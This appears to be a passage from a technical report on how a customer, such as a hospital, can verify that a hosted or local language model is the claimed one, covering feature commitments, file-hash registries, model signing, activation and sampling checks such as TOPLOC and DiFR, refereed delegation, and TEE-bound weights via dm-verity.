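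2. The provider combines these hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree and the last hash is its root. The provider sends the root with the answer.
3. The hospital picks some positions at random and asks the provider to open them.
4. The provider returns the records for those positions with the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. If it has changed a record since committing, the root will not match.

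For a summary of 400 tokens, opening one position takes nine neighbouring hashes, because nine rounds of pairing can cover up to 512 positions.

The hospital then compares the opened features with a public library of 96 probes. Each probe is a short prompt with a reference pattern of the features it activates in the real model. The mismatch with probe $i$ is

$$z_i = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j \in S_i} \frac{|f_j - \mu_{ij}|}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

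where $S_i$ contains the 32 features in the probe's pattern, $\mu_{ij}$ is the reference value of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is the opened value, or zero if the provider's record does not include that feature. Dividing by $\sigma_{ij}$, the normal variation between hardware and software set-ups, keeps small numerical differences from counting as cheating. The hospital averages $z_i$ over the probes it uses and rejects the session if the average exceeds a threshold.

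### Be detected, or pay for the real model

A dishonest provider can commit to the substitute model's features, which risks detection. It can also serve the substitute's answer and run the real model over the same text to get the right features. In Liu's test, this second approach saved only 3 percent of the time honest service took.

The provider's third option is to train the substitute to imitate the real model's features. The table gives the lowest score this imitation reached for each model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a large increase means the training damaged the substitute.

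| Claimed model | Substitute | Threshold | Imitation's score | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.509 | 4.19 | 1.55 times higher |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B-it | 1.09 | 105.89 | 436 times higher |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B-it | 1.09 | 43.70 | 30 times higher |

The protocol also rejected every other substitute Liu tried, including models from unrelated families. In a direct comparison, an SVIP-style check missed all 11 attacks when the provider sent the verifier's queries to the real model, while the commitment protocol caught them all.

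Committing added at most 2.1 percent to processing time when the server handled 32 requests together, but 18.5 percent when it handled one at a time. Liu reports 224 bytes of extra data per request. That equals a 32-byte root plus one opened position with 32 features at six bytes each, so the figure appears to leave out the neighbouring hashes, which would add 288 bytes for the 400-token summary.

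### Doubts about the detection results

The thresholds are less reliable than the wide margins suggest. Liu set the Qwen3 threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs, so none of them could exceed it. An earlier threshold of 1.13, based on the first 64 runs, would have rejected 24 of the next 48 honest runs. Liu attributes most of the shift to a new set of random seeds.

A harder problem is that the library has no pattern to compare the hospital's discharge summaries with. Liu calculates that a provider that invents features for Qwen3-1.7B without running the model cannot score below 44.24 against all 96 patterns. But an honest record also contains only 32 features, so the same limit applies to it. Honest runs scored at most 1.509, presumably because Liu compared each one with the pattern for its own prompt. If the hospital sends the probe prompts instead of discharge summaries, the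 provider can recognise them, as it can recognise benchmark questions, and copy the expected features from the public library.

The cost argument also relies on a single test of small models on one consumer GPU. A model can usually process a finished text much faster than it can generate one, because it processes all the tokens together. A provider that replaces a 70-billion-parameter model with a far smaller one could therefore generate the text with the small model and run the large one only on the finished text, which might save much more than 3 percent. Liu does not claim that the 3 percent figure holds on other systems.

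The hospital suspects it is getting a compressed copy of the claimed model, but none of the substitutes was one. The scoring is designed to tolerate differences between number formats, so an 8-bit copy may well pass. Liu tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters and did not consider a provider that fully retrains a substitute to match the library. For an open-weight model, the hospital could do without the library by running the published weights on the same text and comparing the results.

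## Checking model files on the customer's own machine

If the hospital runs the published 16-bit weights on its own servers, it can hash the files itself. This is useful because a staff member may have downloaded a compressed copy that somebody uploaded under a similar name, or an attacker may have altered the files before the download. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) warns that attackers can replace an open model with something malicious, and reports that real attacks have already exploited some of the risks it describes.

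Fall Risk AI, the small company behind *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity*, makes *Trustfall Lite*, a free, open-source command-line tool that automates the check. This description relies on the company's own documentation for version 0.4.0.

### A scan, step by step

1. The tool looks in the folders where two common programs store models. One is the cache of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the other belongs to Ollama, a program for running models locally. The hospital can add other folders.
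2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of every model file it finds and groups the files by model, since developers usually split a large model into several files called shards.
3. It looks up each hash in Fall Risk AI's registry, a list of known model files in which the company signs every record.
4. If it finds a match, it checks the signature on the record against a public key that the company publishes at a fixed web address.
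5. It prints a verdict for each model.

"Verified" means that the file's hash matches a signed record. "Unknown variant" means that the registry does not contain the hash, but the folder name or Ollama's list of files indicates which model the file is supposed to be. "Not enrolled" means that the registry does not contain the hash and neither of those sources indicates the model. "Pilot available" means that the company could enrol the file but has not yet signed it.

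The hospital can also save the report and compare it with a later scan to see whether the file has changed. This works even for models missing from the registry, because both reports contain the hashes, and it doesn't rely on Fall Risk AI's records.

### What the two modes reveal

By default, the tool sends the hashes to the company's API for lookup, but not the model files' contents or their locations on the disk. Anyone who has a public model can compute its hash and recognise it, so the company could learn which public models the hospital keeps. Fall Risk AI itself warns that hashes can reveal a model inventory. If the hospital has fine-tuned a model privately, the company learns from the hash only that an unfamiliar file exists.

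In local-only mode, the hospital downloads a signed snapshot of the whole registry. The tool then compares the hashes on the hospital's machine and sends nothing during the scan. The company can see that somebody downloaded the snapshot but not which models that person has.

The mode affects what the hospital reveals much more than whom it trusts. In both modes, the hospital trusts Fall Risk AI to have enrolled the right file under the right name and kept its signing key safe. The hospital doesn't have to trust the program, because the company documents how to repeat every step by hand using the public keys and registry.

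A smaller difference is that an API can return different answers to different customers, whereas two hospitals with snapshots from the same day can compare them. The company also gives instructions for checking that the API and the public registry return the same data. Snapshots also go out of date. The company warns that an old one can miss models it has since enrolled. By the same reasoning, if the company withdrew a mistaken record, an old snapshot would still verify the wrong file.

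### Eight verified models out of 88

The sample scan in the documentation found 88 models in 380 files totalling 600 GB. It verified eight of them, including Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and TinyLlama, and labelled the other 80 as unknown variants.

The 80 models that did not match the registry are not necessarily suspect. They included Google's Gemma-2-9b and EleutherAI's Pythia-410m, both in ordinary Hugging Face folders. These may be exactly the files their developers published, in a revision that the registry did not contain. Another was Ollama's copy of Llama 3 8B. Ollama usually distributes compressed versions, which would not match the hash of the original. Fall Risk AI lists these explanations and says that the verdict does not mean a file is unsafe.

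How much the hospital can learn from an "unknown" verdict depends on the registry's coverage. Let $c$ be the share of genuine files that the registry contains, and assume that it contains no altered ones. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{altered})}{P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{genuine})} = \frac{1}{1-c}$$

If all 88 models in the sample were genuine, $c$ would be 8/88 and the ratio would be 1.1, so the verdict would barely raise the estimated probability of tampering. If the registry covered 99 percent of genuine files, the ratio would be 100 and the same verdict would be a serious warning.

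The hospital's 70-billion-parameter model would therefore get the same verdict whether it were an 8-bit copy, a malicious alteration or the official 16-bit release that nobody had enrolled. A "verified" result is far more informative, because an altered file would not match.

The company has also described the "unknown variant" verdict in two ways. Anthony Coslett, the company's founder, writes on his Hacker News profile that it means the model's name appears in the registry but the local file differs. That would be a stronger warning than the one in the documentation, because the registry would at least hold a record for that model. The hospital should assume the documentation's weaker meaning.

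### A registry's signature and a publisher's

When the tool reports a verified copy of Qwen2.5, it displays Alibaba as the developer. But the signature comes from Fall Risk AI, which states that the tool does not check publishers' signatures. The hospital therefore relies on Fall Risk AI's claim that the hash belongs to Alibaba's model.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry paper, treats every signed statement about a model as a claim "as attested by identity A". The customer decides whether to trust A before checking the signature. Alibaba is the obvious identity to trust about which file Alibaba released.

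OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format that publishers can use to make this claim themselves. HiddenLayer, a security company, developed it with Google, NVIDIA and others at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The publisher's software hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The customer's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The manifest covers the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. This matters because someone could change a model's answers by altering only the configuration files or the tokenizer.

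A publisher's signature means the hospital does not need to trust the website that distributes the model, because a file altered there would not match the signature. The Coalition also wants whoever quantizes or fine-tunes a model to sign the result as a new model. If publishers did this consistently, the hospital could identify an 8-bit copy as a particular signed version instead of an unknown one.

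According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. One of its examples is Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on that model is NVIDIA's, not Meta's, and shows that NVIDIA released this copy. A hospital that downloads it must still trust NVIDIA to have copied Meta's weights faithfully, much as it would have to trust Fall Risk AI to have enrolled the right hash.

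A signature also protects the files only after they are signed. NVIDIA signs just before publication. The Coalition recommends adding an earlier signature, as soon as possible, because a malicious insider could alter the model between training and release. When Google announced the first stable version of the signing software, it said the software's guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

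### What a thief can do with each key

| Signer | What the signer must guard | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fall Risk AI | The registry's private key | Sign false records about any developer's models |
| Publisher with a long-lived key | The publisher's private key | Sign altered models in that publisher's name |
| Publisher using Sigstore | The account or automated process that identifies the publisher | Sign altered models in that publisher's name, with an entry in a public log |

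A registry covers models whose publishers don't sign them, but it concentrates the risk in one key. Someone who stole that key would still have to deliver false records to customers, perhaps by taking over the API or the snapshot download. After a theft, Fall Risk AI would have to publish a new key and re-sign its records. Customers who had stored the old key would continue to accept the thief's records until they updated it.

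A publisher's long-lived key creates the same danger for that publisher's models. Where customers get the matching certificate also matters. NVIDIA tells customers to download it from the company's own servers, which also supply the models. An intruder who controlled those servers could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A hospital that had kept the certificate from an earlier download would notice the change.

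Sigstore, a set of free signing services, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, or an automated build process identifies itself. Sigstore verifies that identity and issues a short-lived certificate tying a new key to it. The publisher signs the model with that key, and the signature goes into a public log. If someone later steals the key, its certificate will probably have expired.

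A thief can still take over the account. The hospital must also trust the service that handles the login and Sigstore, which issues the certificates. Google argues that the log rules out attacks in which different users get different models under one name, but this is true only if customers insist on a log entry and somebody monitors the log for signatures the publisher did not make.

Fall Risk AI uses Sigstore for the scanner, though not for the key behind its registry. The downloadable package comes with a Sigstore statement that identifies the GitHub repository and the automated process that built it, so the hospital can check where the scanner came from before using it.

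### From a verified file to a running model

A scan shows which files were on the disk when the tool read them, but not which model is running. Coslett describes this limit as "artifact identity, not runtime identity", and the company's documentation also states that the tool does not verify runtime identity.

The hospital's inference software, like a provider's, may convert a verified file's weights to 8 bits when loading them, an ordinary setting in many programs. It may also load a model from a different folder, or apply an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Somebody may also replace the file after the scan.

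The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signature immediately before loading the model. In its *secure model verification* documentation, Thistle, a company that secures small devices, describes an application that checks the model's signature at startup and stops if the check fails. Checking just before loading leaves much less time for someone to swap the file, though the file could still change between the check and the load unless the system checks the weights at every read. The check also does not prevent a later conversion to 8 bits. For the hospital's model, hashing 140 GB at 1 GB per second would add a little over two minutes to each restart.

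Fall Risk AI says a second product, Trustfall Deep, addresses whether a running model is the enrolled one, but Coslett's profile describes it as a protocol still in design. The supporting research consists mainly of 13 numbered papers listed with *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity*. Coslett published them himself on Zenodo, which does not peer-review what it hosts, so the papers' claims about runtime identity need independent testing before a customer relies on them.

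An honest hospital can manage without such a product. Its staff have no reason to deceive themselves, and they can read the server's configuration, see which file the software loads and at what precision, and restrict who can change either.

### When an auditor relies on the hospital's scan

Now suppose the health regulator sends an auditor to find out which model wrote the summary that omitted an allergy. The hospital hands over a scan report showing a verified 16-bit model, but the auditor has reason to doubt the report because the hospital controls the machine, the scanner and the report itself.

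Fall Risk AI presents Trustfall Lite as a tool for checking one's own machine. Judging by its design, its report would be weak evidence for an outsider. The hospital could edit the report, or alter the open-source scanner so that it always prints "verified". The hospital could also run the genuine scanner on a folder of the 16-bit files while its server loads the 8-bit ones from elsewhere.

The signatures do not solve this problem, because Fall Risk AI signs only a record that a certain hash belongs to a certain model, not a statement that the hospital has the file. Since the registry is public, a hospital that had never downloaded the model could copy the record into a convincing report.

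The auditor could arrive unannounced, start the server from their own disk, and run a trusted scanner. This would be good evidence of which files the server held that morning, but the summary may be months old. If the hospital had put the hash of each monthly report in a public log, the auditor could confirm that the hospital had not changed the reports since, though they could have been false from the start.

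Checking a running model by asking it questions has a similar weakness. *Trust from afar*, which tested this method on GPT-2, concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out a switch of models during the audit.

### Where to put the checker and its key

The auditor could demand a signed verdict instead of a plain report. The signature's value depends on where the verification engine runs and who can use its key. The comparison that follows is this report's analysis, not a claim by Fall Risk AI.

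Suppose first that the engine runs at the vendor. The hospital sends its file hashes, and the vendor compares them with the registry and signs the verdict. The hospital can't forge the signature because the key is out of its reach. It can still send the published hash of a file that it does not have. The vendor could prevent this by sending a random number $n$ and asking for

$$H(n \,\|\, F)$$

where $F$ is the model file and $H$ is SHA-256. The hospital cannot work this out from the published hash, so somebody must process the whole file after the vendor chooses $n$. The random number has to come first. SHA-256 reads data from beginning to end, so if $n$ came last, the hospital could save the state of the calculation at the end of the file and then delete the file. The vendor needs its own copy of the file to check the answer, and a correct answer still doesn't show that the hospital's server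 runs the model.

Now suppose the same engine runs on the hospital's server, along with the key. An administrator can copy the key and sign any verdict. Keeping the key in a hardware security module prevents copying, but the module will still sign whatever the hospital's software sends it. The signature can help the hospital notice when an outsider has altered its records, but it doesn't protect the auditor against the hospital.

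Moving only the key to the vendor protects the verdict only after the vendor receives it. The engine on the hospital's server sends its finished verdict to the vendor, which signs it. The vendor can also add a reliable date and keep a copy, so the hospital cannot change the verdict later. But the vendor cannot tell whether the hospital altered the engine beforehand.

A TEE on the hospital's server can protect both the engine and its key, since the attestation changes if the hospital alters the engine. The auditor must then trust the chip maker, and someone must check the hardware evidence. Because the machine is in the hospital's own building, the hospital also has more opportunity to attack the chip than a distant customer would.

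Even this arrangement protects only the checker, which reads files through the hospital's operating system. That system could give it the 16-bit files while the GPUs run the 8-bit ones. The inference engine would also have to run under attestation, and that attestation would have to be tied to the weights the engine uses. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in TEEs, describes one way to bind a running server to a public commitment to its model's weights.

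The model's owner can also withhold the model until the machine passes a check. A presentation by DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, shows a deployment in which a key service releases the model's decryption key after the TEE submits its hardware evidence. This gives the owner some control over where a secret model runs. It would not stop the hospital from running an open-weight model on another server, because the hospital can download the weights without a key.

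*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design for a verifier and an operator who distrust each other. Taps on the network record what goes in and out of the operator's AI servers, and a separate audit environment examines the workload and discloses only what both sides agreed to in advance. The design uses repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring so that neither side has to trust any digital component, including a chip the other side controls. A regulator would be unlikely to install this in a hospital to settle a dispute over one summary, but the system would stop the hospital from choosing which files the auditor sees.

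## Re-running a hosted response on the customer's copy of the model

Because the hospital's model is open-weight, the hospital can leave the serving to the provider and recompute some of the answers itself. The provider runs the inference engine, and the hospital, or an auditor it hires, runs the verification engine, usually with a copy of the published 16-bit weights. Black-box audits can also use a reference copy, but the auditor sees only the provider's text. If the provider also shares its random numbers or some of the model's internal values, the auditor can check much more closely.

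### Why an honest answer does not reproduce exactly

The hospital can try to check a hosted summary by sending the same prompt to its own copy of the model, but the two summaries usually won't match because the model chooses words partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness by making the model always pick the most likely token. Even then, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one inference engine received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers.

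The remaining variation comes from the same rounding differences that alter log probabilities. These differences depend on batch size, the type of GPU and how the provider splits the model across GPUs. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which concludes that nearly all hosted models give inconsistent results mainly because load, and therefore batch size, varies.

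Most of these differences are too small to change the text. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. One copy then outputs "Patient" where the other outputs "The", and from that point they are continuing different texts.

An auditor can avoid this by feeding the reference copy the prompt together with the provider's finished answer. At each position, the copy computes which token it would have generated next, given the provider's text so far, so a disagreement at one position doesn't carry over to the next. Checking an answer this way also processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating one, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

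Engineers can write GPU routines that give identical results for any batch size. This would allow an exact comparison, but the hospital would need the same hardware and software as the provider.

### Comparing the model's internal values

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider returns a compact record of the last layer's activations with each answer. Rounding mostly affects the small activations, so TOPLOC records only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens.

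Storing each value with its position would take six bytes, or 768 bytes for all 128. TOPLOC instead finds a polynomial that passes through the 128 points and stores its coefficients at two bytes each. Two more bytes store a number used in the arithmetic, so the record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. The records for a 400-token summary take less than 4 KB.

The auditor runs the text through the reference copy, finds the copy's 128 largest activations and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. Each value is a floating-point number, with an exponent that gives its rough size and a mantissa that gives its digits. The auditor rejects the record if more than 38 exponents differ between the activations and the polynomial's values, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match.

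Ong and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3.1, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 families. The largest was Llama 3.1 70B.

| What the provider ran | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The claimed model, on various GPUs and software | At most 28 |
| The claimed model with a hidden system prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. Ong and colleagues set the thresholds after analysing some of the same results, which makes the perfect score weaker evidence, although the gaps are wide. The method is also fast. For Llama 2 13B, it added 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider, and validation took 81 milliseconds.

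TOPLOC is weakest on the kind of problem the hospital complains about. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and think TOPLOC may reliably distinguish the two only if both sides use the same hardware configuration and attention software. Minor changes to a prompt and slight fine-tuning are also hard to detect.

TOPLOC also would not detect the shortcut that Liu considered, in which a small model writes the summary and the large model only processes the finished text, because the record shows only that the activations fit the text. A customer could also falsely accuse an honest provider of cheating by searching for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors.

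### Agreeing on the random numbers

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, needs only the text, provided that the auditor knows the random seed, the number from which the provider's software derives its random choices. Many inference programs choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the random number and $T$ is the temperature. With the seed, the auditor can reproduce every $g_i$ and compute the totals on the reference copy. If the provider wrote token $t^*$ and the reference copy would have picked $\hat{t}$, the divergence at that position is

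$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

Suppose the totals are 6.31 for "Patient", 6.28 for "The" and 4.10 for "Mr". The divergence is zero if the provider wrote "Patient", 0.03 if it wrote "The" and 2.21 if it wrote "Mr". Rounding could explain a divergence of 0.03 but rarely produces one of 2.21. The auditor caps extreme divergences, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

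Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the verifier, so a cheating provider has little room to adjust its output. They also tested a compressed model, tuning its temperature so that its tokens looked as likely as the original's. A test based on likelihood alone then performed near chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

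Batches of 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights, with a batch from the compressed model diverging more than one from the original model over 99.9 percent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues report that detecting 8-bit weights takes a few thousand tokens, which is perhaps ten discharge summaries. They also report that the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues could not reliably separate 8-bit models from the originals. Token-DiFR therefore looks like the most promising text-only method for the hospital.

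The results depend heavily on the model and the hardware, though. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and it is especially sensitive to numerical differences. When the verifier used an H200 GPU, honest 16-bit inference on an older A100 had an average divergence of 0.02, while 8-bit weights on an H200 had 0.01. An auditor who looked only at that average would find the honest provider more suspicious than the one using 8-bit weights. Qwen3-8B did not have this problem. Its honest runs averaged 0.00 on both GPUs, and 8-bit weights averaged 0.01.

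The auditor also has to decide which differences to accept. One common software library diverged so much on Qwen3-30B-A3B that Karvonen and colleagues excluded it from their main set of honest runs.

The provider must let customers set the seed and must disclose how its software turns the seed into random numbers. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, supports this. At temperature zero, the auditor doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used that setting in November 2025 to test five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to the 16-bit reference. SiliconFlow's resembled the 8-bit reference, as advertised. The other three diverged more, but two used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference.

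A dishonest provider could pass such a test by serving the real model only at temperature zero. Token-DiFR also needs adapting for providers that use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens that the large one accepts or rejects. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to do this but haven't tested it.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations and doesn't need a sampling seed. The provider uses a random projection to compress each list of activations into a few numbers, and the auditor does the same with the reference copy's activations. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show that the large model wrote the text, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it with Token-DiFR in critical applications.

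### A checker that does not need the model

The hospital may not have the GPUs to rerun its model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reference copy with small neural networks trained to recognise the model's activations. A platform (a company that connects customers with providers) trains these networks.

1. The platform gives the hospital a secret string of bits and gives the provider only an encoded version of it.
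2. The provider runs the model on the prompt. It passes the last layer's activations and the encoded secret through a small network, and returns the output, about 4 KB, with the text.
3. The hospital runs one network on this output and another on the prompt and the secret. The platform has trained them to give similar results only when the activations come from the claimed model.
4. The hospital accepts the response if the two results are close enough.

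The hospital's networks need about 1.4 GB of memory, and each check takes less than 0.01 seconds. Sun and colleagues tested five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters against six substitutes with at most 7 billion. The check wrongly flagged honest providers on 3.0 to 4.4 percent of prompts and accepted a substitute on at most 2.4 percent. If errors on different prompts are independent, the hospital can make both kinds of mistake very rare by judging the provider on 30 prompts together.

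The secret is essential because, in a version without one, Sun and colleagues could construct an output that passed 99.9 percent of the time without running any language model. Even with a secret, a provider that has seen enough prompts can train a substitute to imitate the expected output. The platform therefore changes the secret every 400 to 600 prompts and retrains the networks after about 200,000 secrets.

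None of the substitutes was a compressed copy of the claimed model. An 8-bit copy may well pass, because its activations closely resemble the original's. SVIP also checks only activations from the prompt, so a provider could run the real model on the doctor's notes and let a cheaper one write the summary. If the hospital requests evidence only for some prompts, the provider can run the real model for those alone. Liu's commitments address this weakness.

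The hospital must also trust the platform, which trained the checker and knows the secrets. Sun and colleagues argue that the platform has a commercial reason to catch cheats, because customers would otherwise leave. But the platform also earns money from the providers' business, and a dishonest employee could give a provider the secrets.

### Several providers and a referee

The hospital could also send each job to two providers and compare the answers. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes refereed delegation, a way to settle disagreements with little computation. It guarantees the correct result if at least one provider is honest, even if the hospital doesn't know which one. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, a company that builds systems for decentralised machine learning.

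If the answers differ, the hospital acts as referee. Each provider sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the hospital finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If one provider used 8-bit weights, its hash for a weight matrix will not match the commitment to the published weights, and the hospital can reject its answer without doing any of the model's arithmetic. If both providers used the same inputs but reported different outputs, the hospital repeats that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

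The guarantee fails if both providers cheat. If they return the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to investigate. Sun and colleagues reject comparisons between providers partly because one owner may control several of them. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a good supply of independent providers.

It also needs honest providers to produce results that are identical to the last bit, or the hospital would mistake rounding differences for errors. Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every supported GPU. It roughly doubled the GPU time for inference with Llama 3.1 8B on an 80 GB A100. With two providers, the total is about four times that of ordinary inference. RepOps currently works at 32-bit precision on a single GPU. At that precision, the hospital's 70-billion-parameter model would take up 280 GB, far more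 than any GPU they tested can hold.

### How many responses to recheck

The hospital doesn't need to recheck every response. Suppose the provider substitutes a share $q$ of responses and the hospital rechecks a randomly chosen share $p$ without error. Any one request has a probability $pq$ of being both substituted and rechecked. The chance of at least one catch in $n$ requests is therefore

$$1 - (1 - pq)^n$$

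With $q$ = 10 percent, $p$ = 1 percent and $n$ = 3,000, the chance of rechecking at least one substitute is about 95 percent. The hospital would recheck about 30 summaries, of which three on average would be substitutes. If the provider cheated on only 1 percent of requests, the hospital would need ten times as many requests, or would have to recheck 10 percent of them, for the same chance. In a black-box audit, the same drop in cheating from 10 to 1 percent multiplies the number of answers needed by 100.

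Real checks make errors. SVIP wrongly flagged 3.13 percent of honest responses from Llama 3.1 70B. At that rate, 30 rechecks of an honest provider have a 61 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the hospital shouldn't cancel the contract over a single failure. With Token-DiFR, one summary is too short to expose 8-bit weights, so the hospital would have to average over many. If only a tenth of them came from a substitute model, the average would shift about a tenth as much as if they all did. The formula doesn't apply in that case, and much of the advantage over a black-box audit disappears.

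The provider must also be unable to predict which responses the hospital will check. Otherwise, it will run the real model for those responses, and the hospital will never catch a substitution, however many it checks. The hospital should therefore choose from its ordinary traffic after the answers arrive. If the check uses activations, the provider should return or commit to them before the hospital chooses. The hospital should also set a seed on every request, because a seed sent only with the requests it plans to check would identify them to the provider.

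### Remaining trust and closed weights

With TOPLOC or DiFR, the hospital doesn't have to trust a chip maker's attestation keys. It must still trust its copy of the weights, the software that runs them, and the threshold that separates rounding differences from cheating. A regulator can repeat the check because the weights are public, but it needs the provider's signature on the original response. Otherwise the hospital could generate a new summary with the 16-bit model and present it as the provider's. One summary may be long enough to reveal a completely different model, but probably not to reveal an 8-bit copy of the right one.

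Most of these methods also depend on the provider's cooperation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many auditing methods require activations or records of the computation that hosted services do not provide.

The main limit is that someone on the verifying side needs the model's weights. The auditor needs them for TOPLOC and DiFR, and the platform that trains the checker needs them for SVIP. The owner of a closed model can recheck its own service to find faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug that degraded Anthropic's service for weeks before anyone detected it. But a customer must trust the owner's report to learn anything from such a check, and an outside auditor can repeat it only if the owner grants access.

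The model's owner may be more willing to give access to the weights to a machine than to a person. In *AFTUNE*, the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the activations that enter and leave each block of layers, along with their hashes. The customer selects a block, and a TEE recomputes it and compares the results. *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits for substitution and heavy quantization using verifiable computation, in which the provider backs its result with a mathematical proof. With either system, the customer needs a reliable commitment to the closed weights. With a TEE, the customer must also trust the hardware.

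## Open weights served from a trusted execution environment

If the provider runs the published weights inside a TEE, the hospital can check a statement signed by the processor instead of rerunning answers. Someone still has to download the published weights and hash them to confirm that the fingerprint is correct, but this doesn't require GPUs.

Tinfoil (2026) described one such system, Modelwrap, in February and updated it in June. The company says it has not seen another inference provider offer as strong a guarantee about weights.

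### Weights load after the hardware has measured the machine

Tinfoil's TEE is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts to keep the host's operator out. As the machine starts, the CPU hashes the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the kernel command line (settings passed to the kernel at startup), and the attestation contains the result. The inference program reads its weights (140 GB in the hospital's case) only after this, from a disk that the host controls.

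The attestation therefore doesn't cover the weights. A presentation at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, describes the same limit for confidential virtual machines in general, whose launch measurements leave out programs loaded from external storage. With ordinary attestation alone, a provider could replace the 16-bit weight files on the disk with 8-bit ones without changing the signed report.

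Publishers' signatures help only partly. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that a signed hash reveals tampering when somebody verifies it. Tinfoil assumes that the host may be hostile and alter the disk after that check. Building the weights into the machine image that the CPU measures would have avoided this problem, but Tinfoil would have needed a separate image for every model, even though most of the software is the same.

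With Modelwrap, the measurement instead includes a short fingerprint of the weights and the small piece of code that rejects any data that doesn't match the fingerprint.

### From a published model to a 32-byte root

Modelwrap prepares a model in three steps:

1. It downloads one fixed version of the model from Hugging Face, identified by a commit hash, and checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums.
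2. It writes the files into a single read-only disk image, always in the same layout, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same bytes.
3. It splits the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes, hashes each block with SHA-256, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree until one 32-byte root remains.

Liu's protocol for committing to a model's internal values used a similar tree. This one combines 128 hashes at a time, rather than the usual two, because a 4,096-byte block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes each.

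The hospital's 140 GB of weights fill about 34.2 million blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill another 267,029 blocks, whose own hashes fill 2,087 more. The next two levels need 17 blocks and one block, and the hash of that last block is the root hash.

Each level of the tree is 1/128 the size of the one below, so the whole tree adds

$$\frac{1}{128} + \frac{1}{128^2} + \frac{1}{128^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{127} \approx 0.79\%$$

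to the size of the image. This agrees with the 0.8 percent that Tinfoil reports from its benchmarks. For the hospital's model, it comes to about 1.1 GB.

### Binding the root to the machine

In the original description, the root goes on the kernel command line. In the version that Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes, the root is in a public configuration file, and the command line carries the file's SHA-256 hash. As the machine starts, its measured code confirms that the file on disk has this hash and then reads the root from it. A different root would still change the measurement that the CPU signs, because it would change the file, its hash and therefore the command line.

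Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives a sample entry for Google's Gemma 4 31B. It lists the Hugging Face commit, the root and the size of the image, which is 62,578,683,904 bytes. That is about two bytes for each of the 31 billion weights, which matches 16-bit precision. An 8-bit copy would be roughly half the size, so in this case a reader could notice some substitutions without computing a hash.

A Linux kernel component called dm-verity enforces the match. Whenever the inference program reads a block of weights, dm-verity hashes the block and compares the result with the hash stored in the tree. It then checks that part of the tree against the level above, and so on up to the root. For the hospital's model, the path from a block to the root passes through four levels. If any comparison fails, the program gets a read error instead of the data.

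Because this happens inside the kernel, Tinfoil can use vLLM unmodified. The technique is also well tested. Android phones have used dm-verity to protect their system software since 2013, and Cocoon's *TDX and Guest Images* describes a TEE system that protects its operating-system image this way, with the root hash in the measured command line. Like system software, model weights suit the method because they are large and nobody needs to write to them during use.

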